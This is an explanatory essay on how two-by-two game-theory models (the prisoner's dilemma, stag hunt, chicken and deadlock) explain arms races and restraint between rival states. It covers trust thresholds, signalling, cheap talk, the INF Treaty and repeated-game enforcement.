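# Game theory and cooperation between rival states on dual-use and strategic technologies

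## What are the basic games, and what do they say about rival states?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other decision-makers do. Scholars of international relations use a few of its simplest models to explain why rival states sometimes agree to limit a dangerous technology and sometimes race to build it. Each model has two players with two options each, and much of the scholars' disagreement is about which model fits a given rivalry.

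Suppose two hostile states, A and B, could each build a new kind of missile, and each must decide whether to do so without knowing the other's decision. The states are the *players*, and their *strategies* are restraint (not building) and racing (building), which game theorists usually call cooperation and defection. There are four possible outcomes, and each state assigns each outcome a number, its *payoff*, which is higher for outcomes it likes better. Suppose A's first choice is to have the missile alone (3), followed by neither state having it (2), both having it (1), and only B having it (0). B ranks the outcomes the same way, with the roles reversed. In each box below, A's payoff comes first.

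| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 2 from holding back and 3 from racing. If B races, A gets 0 from holding back and 1 from racing. A does better by racing in both cases, so racing is A's *dominant strategy*, meaning the better choice whatever the rival does. The same is true for B. So both race and each gets 1, although each would have got 2 if both had held back.

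Mutual racing is also the table's only *Nash equilibrium* (named after the mathematician John Nash), meaning a pair of choices where neither side can gain by changing only its own. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either state could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by racing while the other held back.

T is the payoff for racing while the rival holds back, R for mutual restraint, P for mutual racing, and S for holding back while the rival races. The games below differ only in how they rank these four payoffs.

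### Four orderings of the same payoffs

The missile table is a **prisoner's dilemma**, with T > R > P > S. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) retells the story that gives the game its name. The police hold two suspects but can prove only a minor charge. If both keep quiet, both get light sentences. If only one informs on the other, he goes free and his partner gets a very heavy sentence. If both inform, both get moderate sentences. Each suspect does better by informing, whatever the other does.

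Trust would not help A and B here, because A would race even if it knew that B would hold back. The payoffs have to change, and Oye lists some ways a state can lower its own T. It can buy defensive weapons instead of offensive ones, so that it would gain less from a surprise attack. It can also publicise an agreement, so that it would lose more by breaking it. But Oye also points out that a state that gives up ways of exploiting others often becomes easier to exploit, so its S falls along with its T. Lowering T below R puts the two states in a different game but does not guarantee restraint, because mutual racing remains an equilibrium as long as P stays above S.

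That game is the **stag hunt**, also called the assurance game, in which R > T and P > S. Hunters surround a stag. If everyone stays at his post they all eat well, but if one runs after a passing rabbit the stag escapes, he eats lightly and the others go hungry. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, gives these payoffs for it:

| | B holds back | B races |
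|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither strategy is dominant. If B holds back, A does better by holding back too (3 against 2), and if B races, A does better by racing (1 against 0). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, and both states prefer mutual restraint. A's choice depends on the probability *q* it assigns to B holding back. Holding back earns A an average of 3*q*, and racing earns 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, so holding back is better once *q* exceeds one half, the *trust threshold*.

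The threshold can change a lot even when the order of the payoffs does not. If S falls from 0 to −8, A needs to be 90% sure that B will show restraint before restraint is A's better choice. Jervis (1978) makes the same point in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* with the example of a starving hunter, who is likely to take the rabbit if a missed meal means death, even though he prefers venison and trusts his companions. Oye's remark that only the order of the payoffs matters in a game played once is therefore right about which equilibria exist when each side settles on one option, but wrong, or at least incomplete, about a state that is unsure of its rival.

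In a stag hunt, restraint depends more on confidence that others will cooperate than on changing the payoffs, though a higher S (the payoff for cooperating when the other side defects) reduces the confidence needed. That confidence is fragile. Jervis notes that a hunter might doubt his companions because they could misunderstand the situation, lose their self-control at the sight of a rabbit, or doubt some third member of the group. If he voices any of these doubts, the others have more reason to expect him to leave, and therefore to leave first.

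**Chicken** has the ordering T > R > S > P. Two drivers head straight for each other, and whoever swerves loses face. If neither swerves, they crash. Clifton's numbers again:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A races** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Here each state's best reply is to do the opposite of its rival. In two of the game's equilibria, one state races and the other gives way, and each state prefers the one in which it races. In the third, both choose at random. With these payoffs, each side races one time in ten, which leaves its rival indifferent between racing and giving way. Both race, causing the crash, one time in a hundred.

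Making the crash worse makes racing rarer but doesn't remove the incentive to race. With P at −100 instead of −10, each side in the random equilibrium races one time in a hundred, but a state that is sure its rival will hold back still prefers to race. Both sides will reliably hold back only if the payoff for prevailing (T) falls below the payoff for mutual restraint (R). Restraint is then dominant, because in chicken holding back against a rival that races (S) is already better than a crash (P).

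In **deadlock**, finally, T > P > R > S:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In deadlock, as in the prisoner's dilemma, racing is the dominant strategy and mutual racing is the only equilibrium. But in deadlock both states prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, so no treaty could leave both better off. Their rankings would have to change first, and even moving mutual restraint (R) above mutual racing (P) would only turn deadlock into a prisoner's dilemma. States occasionally try to change one another's rankings. Oye gives the example of the American negotiators in the first strategic arms talks (SALT I), who tried to teach their Soviet counterparts the logic of mutual assured destruction, the idea that both sides are safer when neither can survive a nuclear war.

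The signs of two payoff differences distinguish most of the games. Clifton uses "greed" for T − R, the gain from exploiting a rival that holds back, and "fear" for P − S, the loss from holding back against a rival that races. Both are positive in a prisoner's dilemma, only fear is positive in a stag hunt, and only greed is positive in chicken. If neither is positive, states gain nothing by racing and have nothing to negotiate about, which Oye calls harmony. Deadlock has the same signs as the prisoner's dilemma and differs only in that P is larger than R.

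This last fact makes the games hard to apply, because an observer who sees two states racing cannot tell from the race alone whether they are stuck in a prisoner's dilemma or in a deadlock that suits them both. Wagner (1983), in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, argued that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of the conflicts to which scholars had applied them. Oye heeded this warning and advised scholars to consider deadlock first when they see conflict, before asking why two states failed to realise an interest they may never have shared.

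### Anarchy, insecurity and technology

A and B can't solve this problem just by signing a contract, because states have no government above them to enforce it. Scholars of international relations call this condition *anarchy*, meaning the absence of such an authority rather than chaos. Within a country, a government can enforce cooperation. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* treats national defence as a prisoner's dilemma among citizens, each of whom would rather let the others pay for it, and the solution is a government that taxes everyone. A state that breaks an arms agreement may suffer for it, but no court will reliably fine it, so no outside power can push T below R.

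Anarchy alone doesn't explain conflict, since states under anarchy also sign and keep arms treaties. The *security dilemma*, a term the political scientist John Herz coined in 1950, is another part of the explanation. As Jervis defines it, much of what a state does to make itself safer leaves other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but Britain before the First World War needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and such a navy could also raid German trade and cut off German colonies, whatever the British intended. Jervis argues that the dilemma is milder where technology favours defence over attack.

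The security dilemma describes how one state's precautions can make another less secure. It can arise between states whose payoffs form a stag hunt, in which both prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome. The term is therefore better kept distinct from "prisoner's dilemma," although people sometimes use the two as synonyms.

A *dual-use technology* has both civilian and military uses. A *strategic technology* is one that states expect to shift power between them, whether or not it is a weapon. A warhead is strategic but not meaningfully dual-use, and many dual-use goods, such as lorries, are rarely strategic. The difficult cases are technologies that are both dual-use and strategic.

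Railways were such a case in 1903, when the British army considered extending a line from Quetta to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, and worried that Russia would build one there too. Jervis reprints part of the army's memorandum, which is nearly a payoff table. If Britain built and Russia did not (T), Britain would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost. If Russia built and Britain did not (S), Britain would be much worse off. If both built (P), the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money. The army concluded that, on balance, Britain should build.

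As Jervis observes, the memorandum never mentions the possibility that neither side would build (R), and this biases the whole analysis towards building. The omission also makes it impossible to say which game Britain was in, though the text rules out some options. If mutual building meant spending money to end up where Britain already stood, then R > P and the game was not deadlock. P was clearly above S, so it was not chicken either. That leaves the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, and the choice between them depends on whether a British line was worth its cost if Russia did not build. If it was, the game was a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement with Russia would have needed some means of enforcement. If it was not, the game was a stag hunt, and mutual reassurance might have been enough.

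### How the games reached international relations

The stag hunt, the oldest of these stories, comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. According to Oye, Rousseau used it to illustrate that people with no standing obligations to one another could still cooperate for as long as they shared a need. Its best-known modern reader, Kenneth Waltz, instead used it in *Man, the State, and War* (1959) to illustrate why states under anarchy fail to realise their common interests.

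The prisoner's dilemma began as an experiment. In January 1950 Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close ties to the military, had two people play a version with unequal payoffs a hundred times for pennies (Roth 1993, *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*). The players could communicate only through their moves. One player's payoffs were T = 1, R = ½, P = 0 and S = −1, and the other's were T = 2, R = 1, P = ½ and S = −1. If both had defected every time, which is the equilibrium, they would have earned nothing and 50 cents respectively. If both had cooperated every time, they would have earned 50 cents and a dollar. They actually earned 40 and 65 cents.

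Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment* adds that one player cooperated 68 times and the other 78. These counts and the earnings imply that both cooperated in 60 of the 100 rounds and both defected in 14. The players also kept logs, in which one called his partner a "stinker". The partner was probably the economist Armen Alchian, who, according to Econlib (2013), was slow to reciprocate a mathematician's attempts to cooperate.

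Dresher and Flood took the result as evidence against the idea that people play equilibrium strategies, and in *Some Experimental Games*, Flood (1958) proposed a "split-the-difference" principle to supplement the theory. Nash objected, in a comment that Flood printed and Roth reproduces, that a hundred rounds between the same two people amount to one long game, in which each can respond to the other's earlier moves. His objection seems right, and the experiment is weak evidence about how anyone would behave in a single round. Nash was also struck by how inefficient the players had been at collecting the rewards of cooperation, which makes it hard to believe a story repeated by Econlib that their failure to defect upset him so much that he gave up game theory. Nash's professor, Albert Tucker, later added the story about prisoners and gave the game its name.

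The economist Thomas Schelling was more interested in games with too many equilibria than in games with one bad one. In a 1957 study that Roth describes, he asked people to imagine that they and a partner each had to write down how much of $100 they wanted, without talking to each other. If the claims totalled $100 or less, both would get what they had claimed; otherwise, both would get nothing. Every division that adds up to exactly $100 is an equilibrium, so the mathematics doesn't help the players choose one. Schelling suggested that people look for an outcome that stands out. Two states in a stag hunt have an easier version of this problem because they agree on which equilibrium is better, whereas in chicken they disagree. Schelling's book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) used two-by-two tables to analyse promises, trust and the danger that each side might strike first out of fear of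 the other.

O'Neill (1990), in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, found almost no evidence that tables like these shaped American nuclear strategy, though writers on the Cold War often claim they did. He quotes Donald Brennan, a strategist at the Hudson Institute, who estimated that the institute's reports might fill twenty feet of shelf but that only a handful of pages discussed any concept from game theory. Two peace activists developed the game of chicken, which historians have presented as a tool of the early nuclear planners. Bertrand Russell compared the arms race to the teenage dare in 1957, and Anatol Rapoport turned the dare into a payoff table in 1965. According to Zagare's *Explaining the Long Peace*, game theory then almost disappeared from the study of international relations until the end of the 1970s.

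Glenn Snyder's 1971 article, "'Prisoner's Dilemma' and 'Chicken' Models in International Politics", was one of the exceptions. It began as the first working paper of a centre for the study of conflict that Snyder directed at the University at Buffalo (Zagare 2018, *The Deterrence Project*). Snyder and his colleague Paul Diesing later tested models of this kind against sixteen international crises in a 1977 book.

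The two games that Snyder compared, the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, differ only in the order of their two lowest payoffs, P and S, but this difference completely changes the strategic advice. Jervis observes that in a prisoner's dilemma each state would willingly give up its own power to race if its rival did the same. In chicken, each player instead has reason to give up its power to yield, like Clifton's driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. A visible commitment to race makes the rival yield in chicken, but in a prisoner's dilemma it only gives the rival another reason to race, which it was going to do anyway. A government that misjudges whether its adversary would rather submit than race can therefore choose the wrong policy.

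### What a payoff table takes for granted

A payoff table treats each state as a single person, with one set of choices and one ranking of outcomes. Jervis (1988), in *Realism, Game Theory, and Cooperation*, identifies this as an assumption of the whole approach, though modellers make it for convenience and can drop it. O'Neill cites a model of the Cold War with six players, which are the governments, the electorates and the arms industries (with their military allies) of both superpowers. In that model, the two military-industrial complexes cannot openly collude, but they know how to coordinate to pursue their common goals. An arms race may then be bad for both countries but benefit the people who recommend it.

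The rankings are a more serious concern because everything else follows from them. Jervis fairly criticizes the approach for taking preferences as given, without asking how often states really are in a prisoner's dilemma or how their preferences form and change. Finding the equilibria of a payoff table is quick and rarely disputed, but the table itself depends on someone's judgement about what two governments want. The example of the army officer of 1903 shows how easily that judgement can leave out the one outcome that would have supported an agreement.

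The tables assume that both sides choose at once, but real governments can sometimes wait to see what a rival does. Whether waiting is safe depends largely on S. Jervis argues that a state that could survive being cheated need not race out of fear that its rival might, since it can let the other side move first and then respond. Much of the American disagreement over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb was about this point. Opponents thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive even a Soviet lead. Advocates expected near-certain catastrophe if the Soviet Union got the weapon first, and so estimated S as too low for the United States to wait.

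## Why might two states race when both would prefer restraint?

Two states in a stag hunt both rank mutual restraint first, but they will still race if their confidence in each other is below the trust threshold, which depends on all four payoffs. With *q* again standing for the probability that a state gives to its rival's restraint, holding back earns it *q*R + (1 − *q*)S on average, and racing earns it *q*T + (1 − *q*)P. Restraint is the better choice when

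*q* > (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T))

and the fraction on the right is the threshold. P − S, which Clifton calls "fear", is the cost of misplaced trust. R − T is the cost of misplaced suspicion, which a state pays if it races against a rival that would have held back. The threshold is high when trusting wrongly costs much more than suspecting wrongly.

Suppose a state's payoff is 4 if both states show restraint (R), 3 if it races alone (T), 2 if both race (P) and 1 if it alone shows restraint (S). Misplaced trust and misplaced distrust each lose it 1 point, so it should show restraint only if it thinks the probability that its rival will do the same is above 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. If a new weapon makes it disastrous to be left behind and S falls to −5, misplaced trust loses 7 points and the threshold rises to 7/(7 + 1), or 0.875. A state that thinks its rival 80% likely to hold back would now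 race instead of showing restraint, although its opinion of the rival has not changed. Making the agreement more attractive could bring the threshold back to 0.5, but it would take a large increase in R, from 4 to 10.

A state with no idea what its rival will do might set *q* at one half. The option that does better under that assumption is *risk dominant*, a term from the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. Restraint is risk dominant when the trust threshold is below 0.5, and racing is risk dominant when it is above. With S at −5, racing is risk dominant even though mutual restraint gives each side twice the payoff of mutual racing. In many stag hunts, the equilibrium with the higher payoff is likewise not the safer one, and either is a plausible prediction of what players will do.

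### What people do in the laboratory

Experimenters have tested both guesses. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the best-known early experiment, which used a version of the stag hunt for groups. Each player repeatedly chose an effort level from 1 to 7. Everyone earned more when the lowest choice in the group was higher, but each player paid for his own effort. Everyone did best if all chose 7, but a single player who chose 1 wasted everyone else's effort. In groups of 14 to 16 people, choices quickly sank to 1 as the players saw the results of each round. Pairs who stayed together mostly reached 7.

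These players had no reason to suspect one another of bad intentions. Crawford (1997) notes in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-In, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* that they were uncertain only about each other's choices. Myung and Romero (2013) summarise later studies, in which coordination typically became harder as groups grew or effort became more expensive. The pairs' success is mildly encouraging for a rivalry between two states, but the large groups' failure is a bad sign for any agreement that a single holdout can ruin.

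For two-player games the most useful evidence comes from Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*. They pooled eight earlier experiments with 970 subjects and then ran their own at Brown University, in which students played sixteen stag hunts at once for fifteen rounds, meeting a new anonymous partner each round. R was always 90 and P always 60, while T and S varied. The games with T = 45 come close to a direct test of the fear of being left behind, since only S changes from one row to the next:

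| S | Trust threshold | Chose restraint, round 1 | Chose restraint, round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.31 | 84% | 96% |
| 30 | 0.40 | 74% | 80% |
| 20 | 0.47 | 59% | 40% |
| 10 | 0.53 | 43% | 19% |

The effect of S is large and grows with experience. But behaviour does not flip at the 0.5 line between risk-dominant restraint and risk-dominant racing. In the third row, most students were racing by the end even though restraint was risk dominant.

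Payoffs alone do not determine whether players choose restraint. In a game with a threshold of about 0.43, one session of students ended with more than 90% choosing restraint and another with less than 20%. Behavior also depended on whether students played other games. In a game with a threshold of 0.62, only 20% of the students who faced all sixteen games chose restraint in the last round, but restraint rose to high levels among students who played that game alone. Dal Bó and colleagues tested whether the complexity of the task explained this gap, and a further experiment did not support that explanation. They ruled out attitudes to risk because paying students in a way that should make them risk-neutral changed almost nothing.

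Experiments in which students play strangers for at most a few dozen dollars are a poor guide to how often governments will show restraint. The direction of the effect probably carries over, as does the finding that two pairs of players with identical payoffs can reach opposite outcomes.

### How a small doubt spreads

Unlike the students, governments often don't know the payoffs. In *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, Acharya and Ramsay (2013) show how much damage even slight uncertainty can do. Following Jervis, they suppose that two states are in a stag hunt if military technology favours defence and in a prisoner's dilemma if it favours attack. Each state has a good but imperfect estimate of which it favours.

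For example, suppose two states face a stag hunt when the advantage of defence is above zero and a prisoner's dilemma when it is zero or below. State A knows the exact value, state B's estimate may be off by up to one unit in either direction, and the trust threshold is 0.75.

- A races if it reads zero or less, because it then knows that it is in a prisoner's dilemma.
- Suppose B reads 0.4. A's reading could be anywhere from −0.6 to 1.4, so there is a 30% chance that A reads zero or less and will race. B can be at most 70% confident of A's restraint, which is not enough, and B races. The same holds for any reading of B's below 0.5.
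- A now has to worry about those cases. To be 75% sure that B's reading is above 0.5, A needs a reading of at least 1.
- B, for the same reason, then needs at least 1.5, A needs 2, and so on without end.

No reading is high enough for either state to choose restraint, so both always race. At a reading of 10, both know that they are in a stag hunt, and each knows that the other knows it. The uncertainty that makes them race lies several layers further down, in what A thinks that B thinks that A thinks. Better intelligence doesn't help as long as some error remains, because a smaller error shortens each step of the reasoning, but the steps still continue through every reading.

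The chain depends on the trust threshold. If the threshold were 0.4 instead of 0.75, each step would go down the scale rather than up, and restraint could survive. Risk dominance therefore matters a great deal here, although it predicted the students' choices only loosely. Acharya and Ramsay add that under other assumptions about what states observe, the result can hold even if racing is not risk dominant.

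Probably no cabinet reasons through twenty layers of belief, and the two authors don't claim otherwise. They offer the regress as a metaphor for leaders' deep suspicions about how their counterparts see them. They say it suits 1914, when governments were unsure how much an attacker would gain by moving first, but not 1939, when Germany wanted to overturn the existing order.

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, derive a similar collapse from doubt about the rival's motives. Each state knows what it would give up to acquire new weapons, in money or other aims, but not what its rival would give up. If both hold back, each gets zero. A state that arms makes that sacrifice, and gains a little if its rival does not arm. A state that holds back while its rival arms suffers a large loss. For most states this is a stag hunt, but a few would give up so little by arming that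 they would do it whatever the rival did.

Suppose the costs of arming are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the loss from falling behind is 12, and the gain from arming alone is 0.1. Only states with costs below 0.1 would arm regardless, and there is a 1% chance that the rival is one of them. Given that 1% chance of losing 12, states with costs up to about 0.22 also do better to arm. That raises the chance of facing an armed rival to 2.2%, which draws in states with costs up to 0.36, and then 0.53. After seventeen steps, every state arms. A state with a cost of 5 would refrain if it were more than about 59% sure that its rival would too, yet it ends up arming even though it began 99% sure that its rival was not one that would arm regardless.

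The contagion persists only under a good deal of uncertainty. It can stop if states with low costs of arming are rare enough, because each step then draws in too few others to cause the next. It also cannot start if both sides know the preferences of even one of them. A state that truly prefers restraint therefore has a reason to be open about its own costs and aims, even when its rival is not.

### Whether talking helps

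Game theorists call an agreement that no court can enforce *cheap talk*, meaning messages that bind nobody and don't directly change either side's payoffs. In an arms race, even a state that plans to arm wants its rival to hold back, so every state has a reason to sound peaceful.

Baliga and Sjöström nevertheless found a way for such talk to work. Their states fall into three groups by how readily they arm. "Normal" states find arms expensive and say that they are doves. "Very tough" states, including those that would arm regardless, also say that they are doves, because this gives them the best chance of an unarmed rival. "Fairly tough" states mainly want to match the rival, and they say that they are hawks. Two self-declared hawks therefore recognise that each will hold back if the other does, and neither arms. If one state says it is a hawk and the other says it is a dove, both arm. Two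 self-declared doves hold back unless one of them is lying.

Because the hawks identify themselves, they are no longer grouped with the doves and don't pass their fear on to normal states. When very aggressive states are rare enough, this reduces the chance of a race from certainty to almost nothing. But a normal state will occasionally trust a very aggressive one and be left behind, and Baliga and Sjöström prove that any use of talk that sometimes prevents a race must carry this risk. There are also other equilibria, including one in which both sides ignore all messages and race.

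They illustrate the groups with Anglo-German naval talks. In 1912 Britain sincerely sought to avoid a race in battleships, and Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for 1913, but Germany took a hawkish line and the race went on. In 1935 Germany signed a treaty limiting its fleet to 35% of Britain's, one of several that Hitler did not intend to keep. The categories are recognisable in these cases, but the cases are a weak test because it is easy to tell a sincere dove from an insincere one decades later.

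Acharya and Ramsay reach a more pessimistic result about talk. If only one state can speak, with any finite list of messages, neither ever holds back. If both can speak and each has two messages, neither holds back when racing against a restrained rival does a state little enough harm compared with holding back against a racing one. In terms of payoffs, their proof covers stag hunts with a trust threshold above 0.875, the level that the opening example reached when S fell to −5, as long as a racing state prefers that its rival hold back. They are not sure how much further the result extends.

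Whether messages between states carry information depends on what the states are unsure about. If they are unsure how much the other wants arms, messages are informative because some states value certainty enough to send the hostile one. If they are unsure about a shared fact, such as whether attack or defence has the advantage, they don't differ in this way, and every state sends the peaceful message, so it reveals nothing. Negotiators should therefore expect more from talking about intentions than from assuring each other that a new weapon is harmless, but only if these models correctly identify what states are unsure about in each case.

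### What makes a concession persuasive

When a state's promises are not credible, it can try to reassure a rival by making a risky concession. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) sets out the conditions under which this can work. The central one is that states that want mutual restraint are more willing to run risks for it than states that want to exploit others. A concession then persuades the rival if a peaceful state would make it but an exploitative one would not.

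*Offensive realists*, who hold that states must assume the worst of one another, object that a small concession proves nothing, because a hostile state would also make it as a trick, and that a large one is too dangerous for any state to make. Kydd replies that there is always a concession in between, large enough that a hostile state would not make it but small enough that a state that prefers restraint would.

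*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) restates his model with simple numbers. A peaceful state has R = 2, T = 1, P = 0 and S = −1, which is a stag hunt ranking. A hostile state has R = 1 and T = 2, with the same P and S. The two sides play twice, and first-round payoffs are a fraction *a* of second-round payoffs. Suppose each side thinks there is only a 20% chance the other is peaceful. In a single round, the trust threshold would be 0.5, so they would race.

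If there are two rounds, a state can use the first to show whether it is peaceful. We assume that peaceful states hold back in the second round if both states held back in the first, and that both states race in the second round if either raced in the first.

- A peaceful state that holds back first expects 0.2(2*a* + 2) − 0.8*a*, or 0.4 − 0.4*a*. If it races first it expects 0.2*a*. It prefers to hold back if *a* is below about 0.67.
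- A hostile state that pretends to be peaceful, planning to cheat in the second round, expects 0.2(*a* + 2) − 0.8*a*, or 0.4 − 0.6*a*. If it races at once it expects 0.4*a*. It prefers to race at once if *a* is above 0.4.

The first round therefore separates peaceful states from hostile ones if it is worth between 40% and 67% of the second. Below 40%, a hostile state gains by holding back as a bluff. Above 67%, a peaceful state is too afraid to hold back. If the chance of a peaceful rival is only 10%, the range shrinks to between 20% and 25%. The range never disappears, but deeply mistrustful states have to start with smaller steps and judge their size more exactly.

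In a laboratory test of this game, Yoder and Haynes found that peaceful players identified each other best when the first-round stakes were moderate, as Kydd predicted. This supports his explanation of why concessions work. But cooperation was much less common than the theory implies, which gives some support to pessimists about how often concessions succeed. Even the most convincing concessions left players with considerable doubt, and peaceful pairs often kept competing. Low initial trust also did more harm than the theory predicts.

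### Gorbachev and the missiles

Kydd applied his theory to Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader who had to persuade the West in the late 1980s that Soviet aims had changed. One of Gorbachev's most studied concessions is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which he and Ronald Reagan signed in December 1987. It abolished both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Chekov (2024) counts these unequal reductions among the treaty's controversial features, particularly the loss of the Oka, a newer Soviet missile. The Soviets maintained that the Oka's range was too short for the treaty to cover.

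This is a signal in Kydd's sense only if a Soviet leadership bent on exploiting the West would have refused the same terms. Such a leadership might have refused, because missiles aimed at Western Europe are useful for intimidating it, and giving up more than twice as many as the other side looks like a real sacrifice.

But the Soviet Union gave up less on balance than the count of missiles suggests. The treaty removed American missiles that could have hit the western Soviet Union within minutes, and left in place the longer-range Soviet missiles that could still reach Western Europe. According to Brookings (2016), Gorbachev doubted that it made sense to devote so many resources to the military when the Soviet economy was in such trouble, and the final treaty satisfied the security interests of both sides. A hostile government that was short of money might have liked that bargain too, and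 to the extent that it would have, the treaty was weak evidence about Soviet motives.

Other historians argue that trust came before the treaty. Greiner argues in *The INF Treaty in Perspective* that the missiles would never have left Europe if the two leaders had not first come to trust each other. Wheeler, Baker and Considine, in *Trust or verification?*, likewise study the treaty as a case of leaders accepting vulnerability, though its inspections limited how vulnerable either side had to be. This doesn't necessarily contradict Kydd's theory, in which small early concessions build the trust for larger ones. But it suggests that the INF Treaty was at least as much a product of reassurance as a cause of it.

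Kydd's case is stronger for the later Soviet withdrawals from Afghanistan and eastern Europe. An expansionist state would hardly give up territory and forward positions as a ruse, since these are what it wants. Bowen (2021), in *Getting Your Message Across*, points out that states have reasons to manipulate the information they send, and that cooperation often depends on whether policymakers believe an adversary's signals. Counting missiles also overlooks any political damage at home. A concession that angers a leader's own generals hurts him politically, even if it doesn't weaken the country's security.

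### How would anyone know what leaders want?

All of this assumes that the rivals prefer mutual restraint, and policy depends on whether they do. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, points out that the standard advice is to deter a greedy state, but that an insecure state is harder to deal with because measures meant to deter it can frighten it further.

The psychologist Scott Plous surveyed politicians on how they ranked the four outcomes of an arms race. In *The Nuclear Arms Race: Prisoner's Dilemma or Perceptual Dilemma?* (1993), he argued that the superpowers' contest was a *perceptual dilemma*, in which each side most prefers mutual restraint and least wants to hold back alone, but believes that the other would most like to arm alone. Both have R > T, and each thinks that the other has T > R. A state that is sure its rival has T > R sets *q* close to zero and races however low its trust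 threshold is. A more generous agreement would then do little good, because the mistake is about the rival's preferences.

The politicians surveyed may not have meant what they said. Someone who wants military superiority has every reason to tell a researcher that he would prefer mutual disarmament, and he faces no penalty for saying so. The same problem arises in Baliga and Sjöström's model, where the most aggressive states, the insincere doves, use the same peaceful words as the least aggressive. Answers about what the rival wants have a similar weakness, since a politician who favours more weapons can justify them by describing the enemy as greedy. The surveys are therefore better evidence that politicians describe the race as a perceptual dilemma than that it was one.

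Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, raised a more basic doubt by suggesting that some historical arms races may have been deadlocks. If a government ranks mutual racing above mutual restraint (P > R), it will race however much it trusts its rival, and reassurance only shows it that the rival is willing to fall behind. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that their work can't settle this kind of dispute, because they assume that mutual distrust drives conflict.

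The naval talks of 1912 show how hard it is to tell a frightened state from one in deadlock. Germany's refusal to slow its building fits equally well with a fairly tough state that would have held back if it had been sure that Britain would too, and with one that simply preferred a larger fleet to any agreement Britain would accept. Either kind of state might refuse a plain offer of mutual restraint. A better test is an offer that also protects the rival against being left behind, for instance by letting it keep the means to catch up quickly. A frightened state has much less reason to refuse that offer, while a state in deadlock has as much reason as before.

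## When does the prospect of future dealings sustain restraint?

In a prisoner's dilemma that two states play only once, each races no matter how much it trusts the other. But most rivals deal with each other for decades, and a state that breaks an agreement this year faces its rival's response next year. Restraint can then serve a state's own interest, even without a court to enforce it, as long as the later losses from cheating outweigh the immediate gain.

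Suppose that T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and that each state holds back until the other races, then races in every round after that. Game theorists call this strategy *grim trigger*. A state's *discount factor*, *δ*, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff in the next round counts against the same payoff now. A state that keeps the agreement gets 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − *δ*) in total. A state that cheats gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

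*δ* ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

which is 2/4, or 0.5, with these payoffs. At exactly 0.5, both courses are worth 6.

The discount factor combines impatience with doubt about whether there will be a next round. A government that values next year's payoffs at 90% of this year's, but sees only a two-in-three chance that the agreement will still matter by then, has a discount factor of 0.6. That is enough to sustain restraint in this example, but only because the rival notices cheating after one round.

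If a cheater can race for *k* rounds before its rival answers, it collects T *k* times instead of once, and the condition becomes

*δ*ᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

The discount factor then has to be about 0.79 if the answer comes after three rounds, and 0.93 if it comes after ten.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derives the same condition for states that can cheat at any moment instead of in rounds. His lag includes both the time a state needs to detect cheating and the time it needs to respond. A state that spots a violation at once but takes three years to restart its own programme deters cheating no better than one that takes three years to notice but responds at once. Satellites and inspectors shorten only the detection time.

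Fearon also shows that lopsided agreements are harder to enforce. If the terms give A 4 a round and B only 2, A needs a discount factor of 0.25 to keep the agreement, but B needs 0.75. If a race hurt B more, with a P of −3 instead of 1, B would need only 0.375.

### Too many equilibria, and the last round

Mutual racing is still an equilibrium of the repeated game, because a state gains nothing by holding back against a rival that always races. But by the *folk theorem*, if the players are patient enough, almost any other pattern of play can also be an equilibrium, provided each player averages more than it could secure against a hostile rival, which is 1 in the example. A could race in every third round while B always held back, giving A an average of 3.67 and B an average of 2. A patient B would accept this because its alternative is 1.

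The theory therefore explains how restraint could last but does not predict that it will. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) quotes the economist Jean Tirole, who called this abundance of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches".

A known last round has the opposite effect, because the only equilibrium is then for both states to race in every round. Neither can punish the other after the last round, so both race in it. Both can foresee this in the round before, so they have nothing to gain from restraint and race then too. The same argument applies to each earlier round, back to the first. This is why the equilibrium of Dresher and Flood's hundred-round game was to defect every time.

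Fearon thinks the same problem matters little in practice for agreements with a fixed expiry date, though they seem to face it too. The argument requires both states to know the date of the last round and to know that the other knows it. Small doubts about this can be enough to preserve cooperation.

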